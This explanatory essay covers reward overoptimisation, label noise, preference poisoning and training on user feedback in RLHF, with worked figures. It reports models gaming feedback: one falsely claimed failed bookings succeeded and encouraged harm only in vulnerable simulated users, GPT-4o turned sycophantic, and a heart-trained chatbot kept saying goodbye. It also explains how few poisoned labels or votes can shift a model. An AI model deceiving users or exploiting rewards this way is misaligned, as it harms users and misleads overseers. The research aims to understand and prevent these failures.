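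Reward overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score keeps rising while the real quality of its responses stalls or falls. Bai and colleagues tested for this in 2022 by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained policies on one reward model's scores and used the other to check the responses. The two sets of scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more resistant to overoptimisation.

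This test can detect errors that come from one half of the data, such as a misclick, because the other reward model wasn't trained on them. But if crowdworkers generally prefer confident answers, including wrong ones, both reward models will learn the same bias and agree. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the two models might share such failures.

At an earlier stage of their project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful of two responses to harmful requests. The model could learn what to avoid from these labels, but little about what a good reply looked like, even if every label was correct. Evasive answers could therefore get very high scores.

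According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation occurs with RLHF, with DPO even though it has no separate reward model, and when a system generates several responses and picks the one with the highest score. It can begin before training has made one full pass through the data.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a theoretical limit on how much a policy can improve. In a simplified setting, where the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the gain in average quality is at most

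$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2M)\}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of quality across responses, $K$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy, and $M$ is the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. The limit rises as the policy moves further from the reference, until $K$ reaches $\log(1 + 2M)$. Beyond that point, the limit stays the same, but the policy gains more room to exploit errors in the scores.

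The limit stops rising at a KL divergence of 13.3 with 300,000 relevant comparisons, and at 3.0 with ten. A developer who uses one value of β for every prompt could therefore let the policy diverge too far on rare topics, even if the amount of divergence is sensible on common ones.

An experiment tested how the gain depends on the amount of data, using a large reward model in place of human annotators. As the number of comparisons, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable quality rose roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. The experiment picked or reweighted responses from a fixed model and didn't train a new policy, so it doesn't show how reinforcement learning would behave at the same KL divergence.

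### Correcting mistakes with new comparisons

Bai and colleagues blamed the growing errors at high scores on a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring responses. To address this, they trained a policy, asked crowdworkers to compare its responses, and retrained the reward model on the old and new data. They repeated this roughly every week.

A mistake becomes easier to find once the policy acts on it. In the investment example, a policy that recommends the product 97 per cent of the time would still occasionally write ordinary answers. Around 50 of every 1,000 new pairs would compare the product with an ordinary answer, and their labels would easily outweigh the two misclicks.

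But if training has nearly eliminated the ordinary answers, annotators will almost never see one to compare with the product. With β = 0.1, fewer than one new pair in 500,000 would contain both kinds of answer. Bai and colleagues tried to limit this loss of variety by collecting comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the approach over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and trained a 410-million-parameter policy on the scores of smaller reward models. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts.

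Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round, but a small amount remained after four rounds with every method. For most methods, the gains in quality diminished after three rounds. Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked much better than using only the newest ones.

The starting point for each round also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues used small models and simulated labels, so their results are better evidence of the general pattern than of how many rounds a large chatbot would need.

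New comparisons can correct a mistake because most annotators will reject the overrated response when they see it. But if the outlying labels reflect a genuine minority preference and new annotators also divide 9 to 1, the reward model learns the same score gap, and training with a small β eliminates the minority's answer again.

### How much random error a policy can tolerate

Labelling errors spread evenly across a dataset do little harm until they become very common. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and deliberately mislabelled between 5 and 50 per cent of comparisons. They then used DPO to train T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, to summarise Reddit posts or act as a helpful assistant.

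Each policy's win rate was the share of test prompts on which the larger model scored its response above one from the policy before DPO. When fewer than 30 per cent of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. When more than 40 per cent were wrong, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at an error rate of 45 per cent, but at 50 per cent, where the labels contained no information, it made the model slightly worse.

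Under the Bradley-Terry model, we would expect a similar curve. Suppose 90 per cent of annotators prefer B to A, and a random share of the labels are then flipped by accident. The last column shows how often the best policy writes B when β = 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues used, and the reference policy writes A and B equally often.

| Labels flipped | Labels favouring B | Score gap | Policy writes B |
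|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 99% |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 95% |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 89% |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 79% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Random flips shrink the gap without changing which response is ahead, and a policy trained with a small β turns even a small gap into a strong preference. These figures assume unlimited labels. With a limited number, chance can put the wrong response ahead, and the risk grows as the gap shrinks. If a fraction ε of labels is wrong, the average lead per label is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to measure it as precisely. That is about 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent.

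A stronger KL penalty didn't reduce the harm from these errors, and in some cases it made the results worse. This is consistent with the investment example. When errors are random and plentiful data cover every kind of response, training on the scores still improves the policy, so a stronger penalty mainly limits that improvement. The penalty is more useful when a few errors make an unusual response look excellent.

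Gao and colleagues also tested label errors that were more common when two responses had similar scores. At the same overall rate, these did about as much harm as errors spread evenly. But dropping the pairs with similar scores helped only when the errors were concentrated there, since evenly spread errors were just as common in the remaining pairs. The researchers chose which pairs to drop using the same model that defined the correct labels, which a real developer doesn't have.

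The paper defines noise as any label that disagrees with the large reward model. It cites real datasets where 20 to 40 per cent of labels disagree with a trusted source, such as experts, but some of those labels may be minority preferences. A developer whose dataset has a 30 per cent disagreement rate therefore can't use the paper's curve to tell how much damage the labels do. The win rate also can't show harm to a minority, because a policy that satisfied only the majority could still win every comparison.

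### Few labels or many?

Errors concentrated on one topic can change a model's behaviour on that topic even when they affect a tiny share of the dataset. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, of which 200 set a cautious answer about inheritance against a bold one, and annotators preferred the cautious answer in 180 of them. Someone who wanted the model to give the bold answer would have to change 81 labels, or 0.08 per cent of the dataset, to give that answer a majority. If 20,000 comparisons covered the topic with the same split, they would have to change 8,001 labels, or 8 per cent of the dataset. Random errors would have to flip more than half of all the labels to have the same effect.

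The two targeted cases involve very different shares of the whole dataset, but both require changing about 40 per cent of the labels on the topic. Studies can therefore find that few or many labels are needed, depending on what they measure and how much good data counteracts the change.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove a related limit in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They study a simplified form of DPO in which the policy depends on a fixed set of features. To make training produce a particular policy, an attacker must change at least

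$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

labels. The vector $g$ is the gradient of the training loss on the original data, calculated at the policy the attacker wants. Its length measures how strongly the original data and the regularisation would push training away from that policy.

The loss sums over all comparisons, so if every part of the dataset grows in proportion, the minimum number of label changes needed to alter the policy grows roughly in proportion too. Where few comparisons bear on a behaviour, the original labels do little to counteract the changed ones, so the minimum can be small. A smaller β weakens the effect of each changed label, but it also weakens the effect of the correct labels, so it isn't a reliable defence.

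The limit is the minimum number of label changes an attacker needs, and the attacker may need more. Some behaviours may be impossible to produce this way, because the attacker can relabel only the pairs already in the dataset. The features of a real language model also change during training, so the calculation doesn't give a safe number of bad labels for a commercial chatbot.

An attacker can also add new comparisons instead of changing existing labels. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues found that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Adding a label shifts the margin between the two sides by one vote, while changing a label shifts it by two because the vote moves from one side to the other. In the inheritance example, an attacker would have to add 161 labels to get the same result as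 changing 81. Adding labels may still be easier if the developer accepts feedback from anyone who uses the model.

The number also depends on whether we look at the reward model or the policy. The table shows the 200 inheritance comparisons as more labels change, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often.

| Labels changed | Votes for cautious and bold | Score gap | Policy's odds of cautious to bold |
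|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180:20 | 2.20 | 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 30 | 150:50 | 1.10 | 59,000 to 1 |
| 69 | 111:89 | 0.22 | 9 to 1 |
| 80 | 100:100 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 91 | 89:111 | −0.22 | 1 to 9 |

Changing 30 labels halves the score gap, but the policy still almost always gives the cautious answer. Nearly all of the shift in its behaviour happens between about 70 and 90 changed labels. A developer who tests only the policy could therefore miss serious damage to the reward model, and a few more bad labels might then reverse the policy's answer. In the investment example, by contrast, two labels changed the policy completely because they put a new response in first place.

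How well the data cover different kinds of responses also matters in the theory of corrupted datasets. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) study training methods designed to withstand bad data. They assume that an attacker can alter both the responses and the labels in any fraction ε of the comparisons, and prove limits on how much worse the trained policy can be than the best one.

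If the comparisons cover every kind of difference between responses well, the limit on the possible loss shrinks almost in proportion to ε, the fraction of labels that are corrupted, so halving ε roughly halves the limit. Under a weaker assumption about coverage, one limit shrinks only with the fourth root of ε when ε is small, so halving that limit requires cutting ε to a sixteenth. Another method, under a different coverage assumption, gives a limit that shrinks with the square root of ε, which requires a cut to a quarter.

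These are worst-case guarantees for special training methods in a simplified mathematical setting, and ordinary RLHF has no such guarantee. Mandal and colleagues prove only upper limits, so a policy trained on poorly covered data may do much better than the fourth-root limit.

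## What changes when the labels come from users?

Chatbot users label responses when they click thumbs up or down, add a heart or write back to complain, and developers can train on these reactions without paying annotators. A paid annotator judges every pair in the queue, usually under instructions. Users give feedback only when they choose to, most rarely do, and nobody checks whether they understood the response. Their messages are also part of the prompt, so a policy can learn to respond differently to different kinds of user.

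### How a reaction becomes a training signal

A thumbs up applies to one response, so there is no rejected response to put into the Bradley-Terry formula. One solution is to train a classifier that predicts how likely a response is to get a reaction, and to use the prediction as a score. Another is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It trains the policy on single responses marked good or bad. For a thumbs up, the loss is

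$$1-\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z\right]\right)$$

The logarithm measures the change in the response's probability, as in DPO, and $z$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, which measures the policy's overall drift. The loss falls as the logarithm increases relative to $z$. For a thumbs down, the expression in square brackets changes sign.

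Follow-up messages contain more information than clicks, but they are harder to turn into labels. In a single message, a user might correct a fact, ask for a kitchen analogy and request an unrelated poem. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to separate these parts. The method trains the correction into the model's default behaviour, applies the analogy request only where a similar refinement would help, and learns nothing from the poem request.

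Many user complaints reflect personal preferences. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan is expressing a preference that other users may not share. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used an AI model to sort complaints and corrections from real conversations. The model classified only 48 per cent as feedback that should apply to every user who asked the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of these classifications.

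Because users choose whether to react, their feedback can also reverse a majority preference. Suppose all users give hearts to 0.05 per cent of plain responses. One user in ten loves a chatty style and gives hearts to 0.55 per cent of chatty responses, while the other nine like it slightly less than the plain style and give hearts to 0.04 per cent. Chatty responses then get hearts 0.091 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as plain ones. A model trained on hearts would favour the chatty style, even though nine users in ten would choose the plain style if everyone compared the two.

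### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained models on the heart emojis, or "Love Reactions", that people gave to the Meta AI chatbot's responses. Only about 0.1 per cent of responses received one. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. This correlation doesn't show that responses which attract hearts bring people back.

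A classifier was trained on a million responses, labelled 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart. Responses with hearts were oversampled to make up 10 per cent of the data. In principle this doesn't change the ranking of responses, because it multiplies every response's odds of a heart by the same factor, about 111. But a delighted user who doesn't click gives the same 0 as an annoyed one. When the classifier predicts a 10 per cent chance of a heart, a heart raises the score with a weight of 0.9 and a missing heart lowers it with a weight of 0.1, so one heart offsets nine missing hearts.

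The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the predicted hearts and on helpfulness and safety scores from reward models trained on annotator data. They compared three versions in a live test, each trained with a different weight on hearts and given at least a million prompts. The helpfulness figures below come from the helpfulness reward model.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
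|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28 per cent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000, so the test provides little evidence of how people felt about the other responses. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may send many.

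The farewells arose because people often add a heart as they leave a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained policy therefore began ending conversations itself. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. This could happen even if no heart was a mistake, so removing outliers would not have prevented it.

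The classifier also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a response that refuses their request. Filtering the data with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to counteract this bias.

Another team at Meta gave user reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons, because the researchers found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering. They modelled five user signals, including hearts and written feedback, but used only two: a thumbs up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. These two signals only helped to select example responses for training. Seven of the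 eight versions tested on the public increased engagement, which measures how much people used the product, not whether they were better off.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

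The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a test of the thumbs data alone, so we don't know how much that data contributed.

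Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These are close to what the update was trained to improve, so the tests were unlikely to expose a fault that people enjoy at first. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' approval. It later said this was the wrong decision.

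A year later the company reported another case of a narrow reward with broad effects, though this reward didn't come from user feedback. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select in ChatGPT. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of their mentions of goblins. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to favour responses that mentioned the creatures over other responses to the same problem.

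OpenAI had applied this reward only to Nerdy conversations. But during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread further when model-written responses became example answers for later training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Feedback from one small part of a product could change the responses everyone else gets in the same way.

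### A policy that singles out 2 per cent of users

Developers' accounts describe real products, but an update usually changes several things at once. Researchers can change one thing at a time in a simulation, although the users are artificial.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from language models playing the users. In each round the policy held conversations, and the researchers used KTO to train it on those with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

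In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they didn't see the error. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described harmful urges to a therapy chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training.

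The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded encouragement. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when the vulnerable group was only 2 per cent of users, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and give everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

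The policy got the highest average rating by giving each group of users what that group rewarded. It could distinguish the groups using the text of the prompt, and in conversations with signs of vulnerability, nearly all the feedback came from vulnerable users. The other users' ratings did little to correct its behaviour there, although they made up 98 per cent of users and would easily have outvoted the other 2 per cent in a pooled vote.

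Average scores hide this behaviour for the same reason. If 2 per cent of users were vulnerable and the policy harmed all of them and nobody else, about 20 in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would be harmful, and a standard test set might contain none. In the experiment with that share of vulnerable users, the trained model scored the same as the original on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting outputs on the kinds of prompts used in training, which outsiders usually can't do.

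The harmful behaviour stayed limited to a small group of simulated users, whereas the mentions of goblins in OpenAI's case spread to other conversations. This is probably because the other simulated users didn't reward harmful encouragement, so the policy learned not to give it to them. OpenAI's Nerdy reward gave no feedback on goblins in other conversations.

The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. They first added safety data to the training, including the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. Even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training data, it did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. But it improved the model's scores on the published tests, which made the problem harder to notice.

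They also had GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, filter out conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking. In the therapy setting, it removed many of the harmful examples, but the policy could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

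The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful responses. They argue only that certain minorities of real users might plausibly react this way. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after similar training. The experiments are good evidence that training can produce targeted harm when such users exist, but they can't show how many real users would reward harmful responses.

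### How much one determined user can change

Some users may give feedback to change the model for everyone else. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one person could do this using only prompts and votes on the model's own responses. They built feedback sets in which a small share of the votes favoured false claims or insecure code, mixed them with ordinary preference data, and trained 7-billion-parameter language models on the mixture.

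About 100 malicious items were enough for a statistically significant effect. In a test on false financial news, the model chose the false answer to multiple-choice questions 34 per cent of the time originally, and 73 per cent after training on 100 malicious items among 10,000 ordinary ones. The questions didn't repeat the attacker's prompts, so the change would have reached other users too. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

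Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious items matters more than their share of the data. The ordinary data were mostly about other things, so this fits the earlier finding that a few labels can determine what a model learns about a topic the rest of the dataset barely covers.

The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. With 2,000 training items, 200 of them malicious, it produced insecure code in 60 per cent of its answers to coding questions, but it didn't repeat the invented facts or false news. When half of 10,000 training items were malicious, only 16 per cent of its open-ended answers contained the false content. Training with DPO also had a smaller effect on multiple-choice questions than training with KTO. The researchers didn't test a commercial chatbot, whose developer might limit how many votes one account can contribute or screen out suspicious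 ones.

### When a polite farewell counts as success

A model that learns from one person's daily use has far fewer labels than a public chatbot, so each misread reaction matters more. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a 0.6-billion-parameter model that bought products in a simulated online shop. It attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model judged to have satisfied the customer. The separate model based this judgment on the customer's reaction, without seeing whether the purchase was right.

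The simulated customers were sometimes polite when the model failed. One asked for a pair of loafers, got nothing, thanked the model warmly for trying and left. The judging model gave this reaction the top score. In three of five runs, the first night's training included one to three reactions like this. By the next day, those runs scored between 0 and 3 out of 100 on a set of test purchases, and they never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57 after two weeks, close to the average of 62 for models trained on the true outcomes.

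Models completed a purchase in 19 per cent of test tasks before training, but across all the experiments, those that collapsed did so in only 4 per cent. As models failed more often, their training data included more polite farewells. At least 96 per cent of the attempts used to train the three collapsed runs were failures.

Kongsilp then had the judging model first decide whether a reaction was a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of farewells and polite complaints misread as success from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent. Four of five new runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but the fifth collapsed after learning from a single farewell. The other four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, perhaps because they had so few training examples, although those examples remained accurate.

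These customers were simulated, and Kongsilp designed both their behaviour and the improved judge. The instructions for labelling the judge's training data included an example almost identical to the loafer customer's farewell, so the improvement may be smaller with unfamiliar customers. A large chatbot that pools feedback from many people would also be unlikely to collapse after three misread messages.

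Reading users' reactions more accurately can't help when users don't know whether the model did what they asked. In a second experiment, on customer service, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their request. The judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80 per cent of the attempts it selected for training, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it.

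### What users notice that automated judges miss

If a developer responds to these problems by replacing users with an AI judge, the judge may overlook faults that users could notice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two models revise flawed responses, with and without the user's complaint. On examples from real conversations, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller one, Qwen3-8B.

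A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without being shown the complaint. In cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, Gemini preferred that revision just 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one. The remaining cases may include ties, which Gemini was also allowed to declare.

These figures depend on another automated step, in which an AI model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. On real conversations, its agreement with human annotators was low (kappa 0.24). The evidence is firmer for responses into which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors (kappa 0.81). For those responses, the judge preferred the corrected revision in 55 per cent of cases for the larger model and 81 per cent for the smaller one.

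The study tested whether complaints helped a model revise a response, and didn't train a model on them. But its results suggest a drawback to using AI judges to screen user feedback, as Williams and colleagues did. A judge that can't recognise a correction may discard useful feedback along with the harmful kind.

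## How are outlying labels found, and what is lost when they are removed?

Developers look for bad labels by testing annotators, or by comparing each label with what other people or models would choose. Both approaches catch careless clicks and mistakes, but both mostly rely on how unusual a label is, so they also flag people with uncommon preferences. In one simulation, keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators reversed the majority preference on 17 of the 150 prompts.

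### Testing annotators

One test is to include items with an obvious answer, such as the clearly wrong or off-topic responses that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. An annotator who gets several of these wrong probably isn't reading carefully. But those who pass may still be unreliable on harder items, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that people who passed attention checks still gave inconsistent ratings.

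Another test is to show annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their answers. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5 per cent of the items adds 500 ratings, or $250.

They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough to estimate consistency, but with so few repeats, a strict cut-off would exclude some good annotators. Suppose an annotator changes her answer on 10 per cent of pairs, and the developer excludes anyone who changes at least 4 answers out of 20. She has a 13 per cent chance of being excluded. If the developer used 100 repeats and excluded anyone who changed at least 20 answers, her chance would be 0.2 per cent.

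Repeated items identify annotators who click at random or have no settled view, but not those who misunderstand the instructions in the same way every time. The campaigner who marks down every response that mentions investing would also pass, because her answers never change.

A developer can also measure how often each annotator agrees with the others, but this makes uncommon tastes look much like carelessness. Suppose all annotators agree on half of the pairs, while on the other half 90 per cent prefer the short response and 10 per cent the long one. Someone in the majority then agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 95 per cent of the time, and someone in the minority 55 per cent of the time. A person who clicks at random agrees 50 per cent of the time. The developer could easily tell the minority annotator from the random clicker by showing each of them the same pairs more than once,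 since the person who likes long responses gives the same answer every time.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how often each annotator is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. Its simplest form gives each annotator one accuracy, the probability of choosing the better response.

Suppose an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 says that A is better, and two annotators with accuracies of 0.6 say that B is. Assume that A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand and that the annotators make mistakes independently. If A is better, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The probability that A is better is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 0.8, even though B won the vote by two to one.

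The accuracies themselves come from how often people agree. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their accuracies and $q_{ij}$ is their rate of agreement, then

$$2q_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

In the example, the careful annotator agrees with each of the others on 58 per cent of pairs, and the other two agree with each other on 52 per cent. The left side of the formula is 0.16 for each of her two agreement rates and 0.04 for the third. Multiplying 0.16 by 0.16 and dividing by 0.04 gives 0.64, which is the square of 2a − 1 for the careful annotator. If we assume she is right more often than wrong, her accuracy must be 0.9.

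When many annotators each judge different pairs, Dawid and Skene's method estimates their accuracies by expectation-maximisation. It starts from a guess at each annotator's accuracy, such as how often they agree with the majority. The expectation step uses the current accuracies to calculate the probability that each label is correct, as in the example. The maximisation step then sets each annotator's accuracy to the average probability across their labels. The pair above contributes 0.8 to the careful annotator's average and 0.2 to each of the others'. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

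All of this assumes that every pair has one right answer and that mistakes are independent. Neither assumption holds for matters of taste. Suppose ten people compare long responses with short ones, and eight always choose the short response while two always choose the long one. Starting from the majority vote, the method labels the short response correct in every pair and estimates the two dissenters' accuracy as zero. It then counts their votes for a long response as evidence that the short one is better.

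### Weighing labels during training

Dawid and Skene's method compares annotators with each other, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the policy under training as the second opinion. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's current scores give to the annotator's choice, and $\eta$ the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

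$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The policy trains on the label with weight $w$ and on the opposite label with weight $1-w$. Each annotator's reliability follows a running average of $w$ over their labels.

In ordinary training, a label pushes the margin up with weight $1-p$. Differentiating the RE-PO loss gives a weight of $w-p$ instead. The table compares the two weights for an annotator with reliability 0.9, leaving out the factor β that multiplies both in DPO.

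| Probability the policy gives the annotator's choice | Probability that the label is correct | Push in RE-PO | Ordinary push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01 | 1.00 |

A very surprising label has almost no effect in RE-PO, whereas in ordinary training it has the greatest effect. This protects the policy from misclicks on pairs where one response is clearly better, but it also means that a correct label can do little to change a policy that is confidently wrong. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might treat the wrong labels as reliable if the starting model were badly misaligned.

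They describe a label with very low confidence as turning training towards the opposite answer. Under their formulas, this happens only when the annotator's reliability is below one half. If it is 0.3 and the policy has no preference yet, $w$ is 0.3 and the push is −0.2, so a vote for A raises the score of B. The votes of an annotator with unusual tastes could therefore count for the answers she rejected, rather than simply being ignored.

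Some of the labels that RE-PO discounts do look like errors. One prompt asked the model to classify a text about a Korean film by replying with only a number from 1 to 14. The response labelled better gave the correct number, then invented and answered a string of further questions. The response labelled worse gave the correct number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a probability of about 4 per cent that this label was correct.

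Cao and colleagues tested their models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares each model's responses with reference responses. The table shows win rates adjusted for length.

| Training data | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| Based on UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
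| MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The seven-point gain in the first row depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues obtained it by starting every annotator's reliability at 0.9, while starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave win rates of about 31 per cent. Across all the other settings they tried, the gain was between 1.6 and 4.9 points. Label smoothing, a simpler method that treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and training method.

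The UltraFeedback data don't identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all of those labels as one person's. Only in the MultiPref runs did they estimate a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators. They didn't compare these runs with a version that treated the 227 as one person, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from knowing who gave each label.

Most of the 227 annotators ended with a reliability close to 1, but a group with much lower reliabilities remained whatever the starting value. Cao and colleagues call these annotators noisy. Some may instead have uncommon tastes, since Zhang and colleagues traced many of the disagreements in MultiPref to how much detail people wanted. A higher win rate can't show whether these annotators are noisy or have uncommon tastes, because the AI judge applies its own standard to every response.

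### Comparing labels with models' predictions

Other methods screen for bad labels before training the policy. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) describes one by Wang and colleagues, who trained several reward models on the same dataset from different random starting points. For each label, they averaged the margin across the models. A negative average means the models typically score the rejected response higher, even though they were trained on a label that favours the other one.

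A model that trains on a label for long enough can memorise it, and it then scores the chosen response above the rejected one even if the label is a mistake. To avoid this, the developer can use cross-validation, dividing the dataset into, say, five parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other four. With or without cross-validation, the developer can't find a mistake that annotators make consistently, because every model learns it.

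Influence functions measure whether a label does harm rather than whether it is surprising. The developer needs a trusted set of comparisons and estimates how the loss on that set would change if one label disappeared:

$$\Delta L_{\text{trusted}} \approx g_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on label $i$, $g_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient on the trusted set, and $H$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the loss over all the labels. A negative value means that removing the label would improve the model's predictions on the trusted set.

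Which labels look like outliers depends on who labels the trusted set. For example, if 90 of 100 annotators prefer B to A, the fitted gap is 2.2 and the resistance is 9, so removing one label for A raises the gap by about 0.9/9, or 0.1. The label appears harmful if 95 per cent of the trusted comparisons favour B, because a larger gap fits them better, but helpful if only 80 per cent do, because a larger gap then fits them worse.

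### Combining people and AI judges

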